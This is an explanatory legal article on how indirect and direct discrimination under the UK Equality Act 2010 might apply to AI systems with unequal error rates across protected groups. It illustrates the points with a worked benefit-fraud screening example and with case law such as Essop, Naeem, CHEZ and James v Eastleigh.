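# Indirect discrimination under the UK Equality Act as a test for unequal AI error rates

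## What does the Equality Act's indirect discrimination test ask?

Direct and indirect discrimination are the two main kinds of discrimination that the Equality Act 2010 prohibits. The Act is the main anti-discrimination law in England, Wales and Scotland; Northern Ireland has separate legislation. An organisation discriminates indirectly when it applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic such as race or sex at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify the rule. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, warns employers that this can happen unintentionally.

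Most of the case law is about jobs, pay and pensions, but the test is worded generally enough to cover software. Public bodies and companies now use AI systems to score benefit claims for fraud or to match faces against police photographs, and some of these systems make more mistakes about some groups than others. By mid-2025, no reported UK judgment had decided on the merits whether such a difference amounts to indirect discrimination. Although the statute's meaning is fairly settled, its application to unequal error rates is still mostly inference.

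### The four elements

Section 19 of the Act defines indirect discrimination. The definition has four elements, and a claim fails if any is missing. Suppose a warehouse company hires only people at least 175 centimetres tall. Roughly half of British men would meet this requirement, but only a small minority of women would. A woman of 160 centimetres applies, and the company rejects her.

She must first point to a "provision, criterion or practice" (PCP) that the company applies to her and also applies, or would apply, to people who do not share her characteristic. The phrase covers written rules, selection criteria and habitual ways of working. The height rule qualifies because the company also applies it to men. If only women had to meet it, her complaint would be one of direct discrimination.

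The PCP must also put, or be such that it would put, people who share her characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with people who do not. The leading judgment on section 19 is the UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), which decided two appeals, about a civil service promotion test and prison chaplains' pay. Lady Hale, who wrote it, treated the minimum height rule as a typical case. The rule need not catch every member of the group, so it does not matter that some women are taller than some men and can meet it. Section 23 requires that there be no material difference between the circumstances of the cases compared.

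The third element is that the rule must put the claimant herself at the disadvantage that the group suffers. A woman of 182 centimetres belongs to the disadvantaged group, but the rule does not disadvantage her, so she has no claim. The words "would put" also cover people whom a rule deters from applying. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010), the official commentary on the statute, give the example of an observant Jewish engineer who does not apply to a training company because it always holds its selection exercises on Saturdays. He has a claim unless the company can justify the practice. By the same reasoning, so would a short woman who read the warehouse's advertisement and did not apply because of the height rule.

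Finally, the company must be unable to show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The burden of proof at this justification stage is on the company. It might argue that its shelves are high and that short workers have accidents reaching for them. Safety is a legitimate aim, but a height rule may not be a proportionate way to pursue it, particularly if a set of steps would solve the problem.

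The fourth element, justification, is part of the definition of indirect discrimination. If the company justifies its rule, it has not discriminated, however few women it hires. The UK Supreme Court stressed that there is no unlawful discrimination until all four elements are present, and that there is "no shame" in having to justify a rule. It gave fitness standards for firefighters as an example of a PCP that may have very good reasons behind it. Writing on AI often overlooks this. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) complain that computer scientists tend to treat a statistical disparity between groups as discrimination in itself, when in UK law it only starts the inquiry.

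### Who can claim, and against whom

Section 19 covers eight characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The Act protects pregnancy and maternity through separate provisions. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, so a claimant can compare foreign nationals with British ones. An age group can be a single age or a range of ages.

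Income, education and postcode are not protected characteristics. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a lender whose algorithm rejects an applicant for owning an Android phone rather than an iPhone. They argue that this may well be unfair but is not unlawful, because neither spending habits nor poverty is protected. That is correct, but if Android owners were disproportionately members of one ethnic group, the phone criterion would be a PCP like any other, and the lender might have to justify it.

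The Act places duties on government, employers, landlords and providers of goods and services, but does not cover private choices such as picking friends by religion. Section 39, for instance, forbids an employer to discriminate in the terms it offers or in access to promotion, transfer, training and other benefits. Other parts of the Act cover services and public functions, meaning the work that public authorities do in governing and policing. A police face search or a government check on benefit claims falls most naturally under these parts. Coverage varies slightly between settings. Legal Action Group's *Introduction and statutory machinery* notes that the Act protects marriage and civil partnership only at work. When an AI system is involved, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions about people, is normally responsible because it applies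 the PCP to them.

Section 19 requires the claimant to have the characteristic in question, so until recently the Act's wording did not cover a short man turned away by the warehouse, although the rule excluded him too. EU law was broader. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters about six metres up, out of reach, in a mainly Roma district, and a shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained. The European Court of Justice held that people in that position could claim because they had suffered the disadvantage alongside the group. British claimants could rely on the ruling while courts had to read the Act in the light of EU law, an obligation that was due to end at the close of 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Equality Act 2010 (Amendment) Regulations 2023* (2023) explains that ministers wrote the principle into the Act to preserve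 it.

The result is section 19A of the Equality Act 2010, in force since 1 January 2024. It applies to the same eight characteristics. A PCP must still put people with a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the defendant must still fail to justify it. But the claimant is now someone without the characteristic whom the PCP puts at "substantively the same disadvantage". The short man can claim under that wording. The law firm DLA Piper's *Changes to the Equality Act with effect from 1 January 2024* (2024) illustrates the idea with *Rollett v British Airways*, a dispute over shift changes in which one claimant was a British employee living in Europe. The changes affected staff who commuted from abroad. If most of those staff are foreign nationals, a British colleague who makes the same journey suffers the same disadvantage.

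### Direct discrimination, and why intention does not matter

Under section 13, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* give two examples. In one, an employer hires a man over a woman because the employer assumes that women lack the strength for the job. In the other, an employer rejects a white applicant with an African-sounding name, believing that the applicant is black.

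In direct discrimination, the protected characteristic must be the reason for the treatment. In indirect discrimination, everyone gets the same treatment, but the provision, criterion or practice (PCP) must cause the disadvantage. The UK Supreme Court has said that the ban on direct discrimination aims at equal treatment, while the ban on indirect discrimination aims at a level playing field, and so at equal results unless the defendant can justify unequal ones.

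Whether a claimant can prove direct or indirect discrimination matters because a defendant can always try to justify indirect discrimination, but generally cannot justify direct discrimination unless the characteristic is age. For example, an employer that sorts applicants by sex cannot defend the practice by showing that men are stronger on average or that the sorting saves money.

Neither direct nor indirect discrimination depends on intention. Direct discrimination depends on the reason for the treatment, but a reason is not the same as a motive. A manager who keeps women off the night shift to spare them a dangerous walk home means well, but still treats them less favourably because they are women. The courts have held since 1989 that a claimant need not prove a hostile or malicious motive, and they have found direct discrimination where the bias may have been subconscious. Indirect discrimination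 does not depend on intention because none of its four elements refers to anyone's state of mind. The warehouse company may never have thought about women when it chose 175 centimetres. Intention matters only when a court considers remedies. Under sections 119 and 124 of the Act, a court or tribunal that finds unintended indirect discrimination must consider other remedies before it awards damages.

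Because the test does not depend on intention, nobody has to decide whether a statistical model can intend anything, or look for evidence that its developers were prejudiced. Sargeant and Magnusson find that US law gives intention more weight in direct discrimination cases than UK law does, which limits how far American writing on algorithmic bias applies to Britain.

### From Griggs to the 2010 Act

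Histories of indirect discrimination usually start with the US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them black. Until 1965 it employed black workers only in its labouring department, where every job paid less than any job elsewhere in the plant. When it ended that policy, it required a high school diploma to move out of the department. In July 1965, on the day the Civil Rights Act's employment provisions took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new staff who wanted a job outside labouring.

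These rules applied to everyone. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had completed high school, compared with 12% of black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates had passed a battery of tests that included the two Duke Power used. White employees without diplomas who had been hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotion. The court held that the statute forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. The court accepted that the company had no discriminatory purpose, and Duke Power even paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school, but neither fact was a defence.

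Britain legislated along similar lines four years later. Under the Sex Discrimination Act 1975, an employer discriminated by applying a "requirement or condition" with which a considerably smaller proportion of women than of men could comply, unless the employer could show it was justifiable. The Race Relations Act 1976 used essentially the same definition. Neither Act defined "justifiable", and much of its meaning came from the European Court of Justice. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), a German department store had refused an occupational pension to a long-serving part-time employee because she had not worked full time for 15 years. The court held that excluding part-timers breached the rule of equal pay if it affected far more women than men, unless the store could show objective reasons unrelated to sex. The store's chosen means had to meet a real business need and be appropriate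 and necessary for meeting it. The House of Lords soon took this test into British law, and the word "proportionate" in section 19 comes from it.

The other half of the definition also changed when an EU directive of 1997 replaced the language of requirements with "provision, criterion or practice". The Race Directive of 2000 then made it enough that a practice *would* put a group at a disadvantage. Both changes were written into Parliament's older statutes in 2003, but only for the fields that EU law covered. The 2010 Act applied a single definition across all its fields and extended indirect discrimination to disability for the first time. The UK Supreme Court thought it inconceivable that any later version of the definition was meant to protect people less than an earlier one.

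The change of wording probably matters for AI. A fraud score is hard to describe as a requirement that a person can or cannot comply with, because nobody is asked to do anything. Scoring everyone and investigating those who score highly is much easier to describe as a practice.

### Measuring unequal errors

Suppose a public body pays a benefit and uses a screening tool to look for fraud. The tool scores each claimant and flags those who score above a threshold. An official holds up each flagged claimant's payment while checking the claim. In one year the tool assesses 10,000 people in two groups that differ in a protected characteristic, say ethnic origin. The example assumes we know exactly who was honest, which real deployers seldom do.

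| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent | 400 | 100 |
| Honest | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 320 | 80 |
| Honest and flagged | 380 | 190 |
| All flagged | 700 | 270 |

An error-rate audit is a statistical comparison of a system's mistakes across groups, and three measures do most of the work in one.

The *selection rate* is the share of assessed people whom the tool flags, rightly or wrongly. It is 8.75% for A (700 out of 8,000) and 13.5% for B (270 out of 2,000). Equal selection rates are roughly what computer scientists call statistical parity.

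The *false positive rate* is the share of honest people whom the tool flags. It is 5% in A (380 out of 7,600) and 10% in B (190 out of 1,900). This rate measures an honest claimant's risk of having a payment held up.

*Precision* is the share of flagged people who really were fraudulent. In group A it is 320 out of 700, about 46%, and in group B it is 80 out of 270, about 30%. This is the figure that matters to an official reviewing flagged files, who should expect about seven in ten of the people flagged in group B to be innocent.

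People often confuse the last two measures, which can make a tool look far better or far worse than it is. In group A, the tool wrongly flags 5% of honest people, and 54% of its flags are wrong. A deployer could accurately quote only the first figure, or a campaigner only the second.

Fraud is equally common in both groups, at 5%, and the tool catches 80% of it in each. So the gap does not arise because group B commits more fraud, or because the tool gives up some accuracy about honest people in B to catch more of the guilty there. The whole difference falls on people who did nothing wrong. Group A has more honest people flagged because it is four times the size, but group B accounts for a third of the honest people flagged and only a fifth of those assessed.

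The tool flags honest people in group B twice as often as honest people in group A, which already gives the outline of a section 19 claim. The deployer applies the tool to everyone, and an honest member of B whose payment it has held up has suffered something that members of B suffer more often than members of A. Section 19A might also cover the 380 honest people in A, for whom a frozen payment is just as bad, though this is unsettled. But the difference may still be lawful, because the statute does not specify how large the gap must be or which of the three measures to use, and it allows the deployer to defend the tool as a proportionate way of protecting public money.

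## Which part of an AI system is tested, and when is the discrimination direct?

The public body's fraud tool wrongly flags 10% of honest people in group B and 5% in group A. Before a court could decide whether this gap matters, a claimant would have to name the provision, criterion or practice (PCP) behind it, and a fraud tool has several possible PCPs. The choice affects which numbers the court compares and what the body has to defend. The claimant might also argue that the tool is not neutral and discriminates directly. If that argument succeeds, the body generally cannot use justification as a defence.

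### What counts as a practice

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020) limits what a claimant can call a practice. Mr Ishola, who had depression and migraines, went on long-term sick leave and later complained about his managers. Transport for London dismissed him on medical grounds before it had finished investigating his complaints. He argued that requiring him to return to work without a proper investigation was a practice. His claim was about adjustments for disability, but Lady Justice Simler held that "PCP" must mean the same thing there as in indirect discrimination (Goudie, 2020, *Disability Discrimination*).

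He lost. Simler accepted that a one-off decision can be a practice, but only if it indicates "how similar cases are generally treated or how a similar case would be treated". Nothing suggested that Transport for London would do the same again. *Can a one-off decision amount to a PCP?* (Clarke, 2020) contrasts this with *Pendleton v Derbyshire County Council*, where a school dismissed a teacher for staying with her husband after his conviction for making indecent images of children. The school had never faced the situation before, but it made clear that it would treat anyone else the same way, which was enough for a PCP.

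Software fits this test well because a fixed model gives the same score to claimants with the same details. A clerk's one-off mistake, such as attaching the wrong document to a claim, is probably not a PCP. But if staff in an office habitually accept every flag without reading the file, that is a practice, even if it isn't written in any manual.

In *Ishola*, Simler also said that the employer has to justify the practice, not the disadvantage that a particular claimant suffers under it. So the public body has to show that it is proportionate to use a tool that wrongly holds up honest people's payments as often as it does, and more often in one group. It does not have to show that it was right to hold up an honest woman's payment.

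### Five candidates in one fraud tool

Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, argues that courts can easily treat the use of an algorithm as a PCP. The article is about EU employment law, where the definition is nearly the same. If the claimant names the use of the tool as the PCP, the comparison is between the two groups' false positive rates. The body must then justify screening claims with this tool instead of, say, checking a random sample. This is probably the easiest PCP to plead, because the claimant doesn't need to know how the tool works.

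A claimant who knows something about the tool could pick out one input. Suppose the tool adds points for a recent change of address, and 800 of the 8,000 people in group A (10%) but 500 of the 2,000 in group B (25%) moved in the past year. The comparison is now between these two rates, and the body must explain why moving house should count towards suspicion of fraud. But extra points are not always a disadvantage, because other inputs may cancel them out or the person's total may still be below the threshold.

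The problem may instead lie in the outcome that the developers trained the model to predict. Proven fraud is scarce, so they might have used past investigations as a stand-in. If officials investigated honest people in group B more readily, a model could predict investigations very accurately and still be wrong about fraud. The court would compare how often officials investigated honest people in each group, and the body would have to justify treating an investigation as a sign of guilt. Kelly-Lyth describes a similar problem in hiring, where a model gives high scores to applicants who resemble quickly promoted staff. If the managers who promoted those staff favoured men, the model accurately predicts only whom such managers would promote. Kelly-Lyth suggests that a court could refuse to treat a prediction of "culture fit" as serving a legitimate aim.

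Choosing the threshold is a separate decision, usually made by the deployer. At the current setting, the tool catches 400 of the 500 fraudulent claimants and flags 570 honest people. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 300 and flag 2% of honest people in group A and 4% in group B, which is 152 and 76 people. Then 114 fewer honest people in B would have their payments held up, but the rate in B would still be twice the rate in A, so a court that looked only at the ratio would see no improvement. If the threshold is the PCP, the body must justify holding up 342 more honest people's payments to catch 100 more fraudulent claimants.

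Finally, the claimant or the body could point to the whole process, including the work of staff. In the example, an official holds up a payment as soon as the tool flags the claim, so the later check can shorten the delay but cannot prevent it. Suppose officials instead read the file first and held up a payment only if they remained suspicious. If they cleared 300 of the 380 honest people flagged in group A and 171 of the 190 in group B, they would delay payments to 80 honest people in group A and 19 in group B, about 1% of each group. An audit of the tool alone would still show a twofold gap, even though the final decisions had almost none. Conversely, if officials take longer to check foreign documents, two groups with equal flag rates may wait for very different lengths of time.

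A deployer with careful reviewers will want the court to look at the whole process. The claimant may reply that the flag does harm by itself, for instance because it stays on the record. Which part should be tested seems to depend on where the disadvantage arises. If the disadvantage is a delay triggered by the flag, later human review is a weak answer to the claim.

### Exact proxies

The simplest case of direct discrimination is a model that counts a protected characteristic against someone. If the fraud tool added points for foreign nationality, that would be direct race discrimination, because race includes nationality under the Act. The body could not justify it unless a specific statutory exception applied. Adding points for being under 25 would also be direct discrimination, but the body could try to justify it because the characteristic is age.

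A rule can also discriminate directly without mentioning the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people into its swimming pool free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the rule referred only to pension age.

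The UK Supreme Court's *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018) shows how narrow the proxy route to direct discrimination is. A bakery in Belfast refused to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage" because its owners objected to same-sex marriage on religious grounds. The customer, Mr Lee, was gay, and the lower courts found direct discrimination because of sexual orientation. The Supreme Court disagreed because the bakery would have refused the same cake to a heterosexual customer and would have sold Mr Lee a different one. People of every sexual orientation support gay marriage, so support for it was not a proxy for being gay. The court contrasted this with *Preddy v Bull*, where hoteliers let double rooms only to married couples at a time when same-sex couples could not marry.

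*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) summarises the British test as one of exact correspondence. Everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The paper adds that the decision must actually use the criterion, which must have a significant influence on the result but need not be the main cause. Suppose the fraud tool added 10 points for having received Maternity Allowance, and the threshold was 70. A woman who scored 74 would have scored 64 without those points, and the body would have paid her on time. She would have a strong claim of direct sex discrimination, even if the tool flagged more men than women overall.

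Ordinary measures of correlation can miss such a proxy if an auditor looks only for high scores across whole variables. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues measured how closely other variables were linked to sex in a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They used mutual information, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. The highest score was only 0.271, for a person's relationship to the head of the household. But virtually everyone in the "husband" category was male and virtually everyone in the "wife" category female, so a model that marked down wives would be marking down women.

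### The reason behind the rule

*CHEZ*, the 2015 case about electricity meters in a mainly Roma district, concerned a different kind of direct discrimination. The company's practice was not an exact proxy for ethnic origin, since some of the district's inhabitants were not Roma. Partly for this reason, Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court of Justice of the EU, saw no direct discrimination. The Court, however, held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the inhabitants.

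The court left the Bulgarian judges to decide the facts but listed evidence they should consider. The company had raised the meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. In other cases it had said that Roma people did most of the tampering. When the Bulgarian court asked for evidence of tampering, the company replied that it was common knowledge. It had also applied the measure to every household in those districts for nearly 25 years, whether or not anyone there had tampered with a meter. If the judges found that ethnicity was not a reason for the practice, it could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to justify it.

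It is uncertain how widely *CHEZ* applies. McCrudden (2016), in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, suggests that the stigma attached to Roma people may have driven the ruling, which would limit its use elsewhere. But British law also recognises direct discrimination of this kind. Kelly-Lyth (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, quotes Lord Phillips in a 2009 Supreme Court case about admissions to JFS, a Jewish school. He said that a decision can discriminate directly because its ground is "inherently racial" or because the decision-maker's reason was "subjectively racial". *James* is an example of the first kind, and *CHEZ* is closer to the second. If a public body ran its fraud tool only in certain postcodes because it thought the ethnic group living there was dishonest, the fact that white people also lived there would not be a defence to a direct discrimination claim.

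The EU court has also loosened the proxy test. In *WABE*, it held that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs could be direct discrimination because of religion, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. The ban would not be direct discrimination under the British test, which requires exact correspondence. British courts may consider the ruling but need not follow it, because it dates from 2021, after the Brexit transition ended.

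### Can a learned correlation discriminate directly?

Most writing on algorithmic bias treats it as indirect discrimination. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that this focus is legally mistaken and undesirable, and that some biases in widely used algorithms might be direct discrimination. That classification would help claimants because the deployer could not try to justify the bias.

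One version of the argument concerns combinations of inputs. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, a group that includes all three writers of the earlier article, imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age reveals someone's sex, but everyone who meets both conditions is a man. A model trained on hundreds of variables could contain many combinations like this without its developers noticing.

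The other version concerns the people whose decisions went into the training data. If officials investigated members of group B because of bias, even subconscious bias, each of those decisions may have been direct discrimination. If a model reproduces those decisions, its outputs arguably rest on the same reason. This is harder to establish because, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues acknowledge, judges have dealt with subconscious bias by looking at the facts about a human decision-maker, and have not set out a test that could be applied to a model.

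Other scholars draw the boundary more conventionally. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, accept that using a proxy inseparable from the characteristic is direct discrimination, but classify a rule that disadvantages a group without targeting it as indirect. They cite *Kalliri*, in which the EU court held that a minimum height for police recruits, a rule much like the warehouse's, was indirect sex discrimination. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that discrimination is direct when the decision-maker regards the characteristic as a factor in favour of the adverse treatment. That definition would seem to exclude a correlation that nobody noticed. It would arguably also exclude *James*, since the council meant only to help pensioners.

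For most learned correlations, the conventional view seems right under current British law. If group B moves house more often, a model that penalises moving will still catch movers in group A, so moving does not correspond exactly to group membership. Combinations of inputs are harder, because with enough variables, someone could describe nearly every flagged person in group B by a list of details that fits nobody in group A. If any such list counted as an exact proxy, almost every gap between groups would become direct discrimination, and the justification defence would largely disappear. Courts would need some way to separate real proxies from coincidences. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues suggest asking for a plausible explanation of why the person would not have met the criterion but for the characteristic. This test counts the boys' school as a proxy but excludes a chance combination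 of postcode, bank and moving date.

### A face-matching system that works worse on dark skin

Face matching is harder to classify than a fraud score, because skin colour is part of the image that the software processes. Suppose a shop compares visitors' faces with photographs of known shoplifters, and the system wrongly reports a match more often for people with dark skin. The shop could be treating these visitors differently because of race, or it could be applying one process to everyone with unequal results.

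The argument for direct discrimination is that the system's calculations depend on the face, and that a Black visitor whom staff wrongly stop might well have walked in undisturbed had he been white. His claim is weakened by the uncertainty about this, since the system also produces false matches for white visitors and most Black visitors pass without one. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues read the cases as requiring near certainty about the link with the characteristic for direct discrimination, but only a probability for indirect discrimination. They also point out that a model may be able to infer skin colour from a photograph without that ability putting anyone at a disadvantage. In *Lee v Ashers* the Supreme Court said that direct discrimination is, by definition, "treating people differently", whereas the shop runs the same software at the same threshold on every face.

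So this is more likely to be indirect discrimination, and the shop could try to justify it. The answer would change if the shop used the system only in branches with mostly Black customers because of who shopped there, since the reasoning in *CHEZ* would then apply. It would also change if the software failed for every dark-skinned visitor and for nobody else, which would come close to an exact proxy. If the shop set a different threshold for each racial group, it would be using race openly. But merely knowing about the unequal errors and keeping the system because it is cheap would probably not make the discrimination direct. The shop would have to defend cost as its reason at the justification stage.

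### Why deleting the characteristic is not enough

Removing race or sex from a model's inputs does not by itself defeat a direct discrimination claim in Britain, though developers often do this and consider the problem solved. Sargeant and Magnusson trace the advice to American law, where it matters more whether a decision-maker uses the protected characteristic as an input. Pension age was a proxy for sex in *James*, and Maternity Allowance could be one in a fraud model that has no column for sex. Removing the characteristic also does not change why a deployer chose a postcode or decided where to use the tool.

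Deleting the protected characteristic is an even weaker answer to a claim of indirect discrimination, which starts from a neutral rule. The fraud tool might have made the same errors without ever receiving anyone's ethnic origin, because it also used addresses, work histories and other details in a claim. Sargeant and Magnusson note that deletion may reduce a model's accuracy. They think that including a protected characteristic may be lawful if it improves accuracy without treating anyone in the group less favourably, although no UK legal guidance settles the point. A deployer that stops recording the characteristic also can no longer count how many honest people the tool flags in each group. It can avoid this by keeping the information for audits, separately from the data it feeds to the model.

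## When does a gap in error rates count as a particular disadvantage?

After naming a PCP, a claimant has to show that it puts her group at a particular disadvantage. The fraud tool wrongly flags honest people in group B twice as often as in group A. This seems to support her case, but the Act does not set a measure or a minimum gap, so she has to rely on case law. The closest precedent for an opaque AI model is *Essop*, which concerned a promotion test whose very unequal results nobody could explain.

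### Essop: a gap without an explanation

From 2007 to 2013, Home Office staff in all jobs had to pass the same Core Skills Assessment before they could seek promotion to certain management grades. Mr Essop, an immigration officer, was one of 49 people who brought claims after failing it. In 2010 a firm of occupational psychologists told the Home Office that the pass rate of black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white pass rate. The pass rate of candidates aged 35 or older was 37.4% of that of younger candidates. If the groups had been equally likely to pass, chance would have produced gaps this large about once in 1,000 times.

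The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove why their groups did worse. The employment tribunal agreed, the Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, and the Court of Appeal sided with the Home Office. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the claimants. Lady Hale said that no version of the definition since 1975 had required an explanation. She gave the example of chess, in which women have on average achieved lower grades than men, with no generally accepted reason why. An employer that required a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage, she said. Claimants must show that the PCP causes the disadvantage. They commonly use statistics to do so, although Lady Hale warned that a correlation is not the same as a causal link.

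The Supreme Court sent the claims back to the tribunal without deciding whether the Home Office could justify the test. The Home Office settled for £1,078,000 in 2019, three days into the hearing, without admitting liability. Garden Court Chambers, whose barrister represented most of the claimants, reports in *Essop & Others v Home Office landmark indirect race and age discrimination* (2019) that the reason for the gap was still unknown. In an earlier case about the same test, brought by Home Office technology officer Graham Dean, a tribunal had found indirect discrimination and rejected the justification.

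### Naeem: a gap with an innocent explanation

In the second appeal, the cause of the pay gap was known. Until 2002 the Prison Service hired Muslim chaplains only by the session, because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners to need salaried ones. Mr Naeem, an imam, began sessional work in 2001 and joined the salaried staff in 2004. Chaplains' pay rose with length of service, and at that time it took 17 years to reach the top of the scale from the bottom. In April 2011 the average basic pay was £31,847 for Muslim chaplains and £33,811 for Christian ones, a difference of about 6%. A Christian chaplain who had joined the salaried staff on the same day as Mr Naeem and received the same appraisals would have earned the same as him.

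The Court of Appeal thought the pay scale did not disadvantage the Muslim chaplains in the legal sense, because their recent start dates did not reflect anything peculiar to them as Muslims. Lady Hale replied that the same could be said of almost any provision, criterion or practice. Doing most of the childcare is not peculiar to womanhood, yet courts accept that rewarding long service can disadvantage women who have taken career breaks. The reason for a gap may be genetic or social, or it may be another rule, and it need not be unlawful or under the employer's control. Mr Naeem still lost his appeal, because the employment tribunal had found the pay scale justified and the Supreme Court saw no error of law that would allow it to disturb that finding.

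Together the two rulings help people who challenge opaque models. A claimant flagged by a model with hundreds of inputs does not have to find out which inputs raised her score, or whether the training data contained too few people like her. The deployer also cannot defeat the claim at this stage by blaming the supplier's data or social conditions. Suppose members of group B have patchier records because more of them moved to Britain recently, and the tool delays their payments as a result. The public body has to justify the tool even though it did not cause the gaps in their records. The claimant still has to show a causal link between the PCP and the disadvantage, which is harder if an official reads the file before delaying a payment.

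### Who in the group suffers the disadvantage?

Section 19(2)(c) requires the claimant to suffer the group's disadvantage herself, but the lower courts in *Essop* disagreed about what that disadvantage was. If it was a greater *likelihood* of failing, every older or minority candidate suffered it, including those who passed. Lady Hale preferred to define it as failure itself, which is more likely for members of the group but happens to only some of them. An honest person in group B therefore meets the requirement if the body holds up their payment but not otherwise, although every honest person in the group runs the same 10% risk.

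This definition avoids a problem of proof. If the tool flagged honest people in group B at group A's rate, it would flag 95 of them instead of 190. Nobody can tell which of the 190 are the extra 95. If each claimant had to prove that she was one of them, all 190 would probably lose. Under *Essop*, she only has to show that the tool flagged her and that she lost something as a result.

The deployer can still defeat a claim by showing that something else caused the harm. Lady Hale gave the examples of candidates who did not prepare, went to the wrong place or did not finish the test. The nearest equivalent here might be a woman who typed the wrong account number into her claim, because any check would have stopped the payment.

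A man in group B who did commit fraud, and whom the tool correctly flagged, would very likely lose a claim. The body has held up his payment too, so on a literal reading he has suffered the disadvantage. But the body could reply that his own conduct caused the delay, or that his fraud is a material difference between his circumstances and those of honest people, which section 23 does not allow in the comparison. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, advises in its *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations, 2026* (2026) that an "unjustified sense of grievance" is not a disadvantage. The commission later issued the draft unchanged, and Business Wales' *Services Code of Practice comes into force* reported that it took effect on 5 August 2026. The code is not law, but courts must consider any part of it that seems relevant.

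A fraudster in group B would have a stronger claim if the tool caught a larger share of fraudsters in his group. If it caught 80% of them in group B and only 40% in group A, he could compare himself with fraudsters in A, who are in the same circumstances but half as likely to lose their money. *Essop* does not settle whether a court would accept his claim.

### Choosing the pool

The court compares the groups within a pool of people. In *Naeem* the Employment Appeal Tribunal had looked only at chaplains hired since 2002, among whom there was no pay gap. The UK Supreme Court held that the pool was all the chaplains, because the pay scale affected all of them. Lady Hale saw "no warrant" for including only some of the people a PCP affects, so identifying the PCP will generally identify the pool. She also cited the principle that the disputed condition should not be built into the pool.

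The new code follows this approach. In one example, a council prints a leaflet about its services without an easy-to-read version. The pool is everyone who might reasonably use those services. The national population would be too wide, since most people in Britain have no interest in this council. The EHRC adds that more than one pool may occasionally be suitable, in which case the court picks the one that tests the allegation most realistically.

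For the fraud tool, the natural pool is the 10,000 people it assessed. The 970 people it flagged would be a poor choice, because being flagged is what is in dispute. The false positive rate also leaves some people out, since it covers only honest people. A claimant could defend this by arguing that fraudsters are in materially different circumstances. Or she could keep everyone in the pool and count wrongful flags as a share of all those assessed. This gives 4.75% for group A (380 out of 8,000) and 9.5% for group B (190 out of 2,000), so group B's rate is still twice group A's.

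The court also has to decide how finely to divide the groups. Another of the code's examples is a nursing home that turns away people with sickle cell disease, which is common in some African ethnic groups and not in others. Comparing Africans with non-Africans could hide the disadvantage. The psychologists in *Essop* had put all non-white candidates into a single group to make their analysis more reliable, and the tribunal left open whether this was appropriate. Every error-rate audit involves the same choice. A single figure for ethnic minorities may conceal a high error rate for Black women, but a separate figure for Black women will be less reliable because it is based on fewer people.

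### No fixed threshold

The best-known British case on how large a gap must be is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Secretary of State for Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith* (2000). Two women dismissed in 1991 could not claim unfair dismissal because they had worked for their employers for less than two years. The government had extended that qualifying period to all employers in 1985, when 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it. The legal test at the time was whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than men could comply.

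At the European Court of Justice, the women argued that anything more than a minimal difference was enough, the British government wanted a markedly different impact, and the European Commission proposed that statistical significance should suffice. The court kept the "considerably smaller" test. In its view, the 1985 figures alone did not appear to meet that test, but a smaller gap could count if it was persistent and relatively constant. From 1985 to 1990 the gap stayed between 7.8 and 8.8 percentage points. In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls placed the figures "in borderline country" and held, with two colleagues, that they were enough. The other two judges disagreed. The government still won because it had justified the rule.

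The current wording, "particular disadvantage", does not set a number either. EHRC advises that the PCP must disadvantage a greater proportion of the group than of other people, and that the significance of a difference depends on context, including the size of the pool and the actual numbers behind the proportions. Mishcon de Reya's *Does statistical bias equal discrimination* (2023) lists cases with different outcomes. One court found discrimination where 80% of the people harmed by a policy shared a characteristic, while another found none at 60%. Percentages like these mean little without the make-up of the pool. If women are 60% of the people harmed and 60% of the pool, there is no gap. In the fraud example, group B is only a third of the honest people flagged, but it is over-represented because it is a fifth of the pool.

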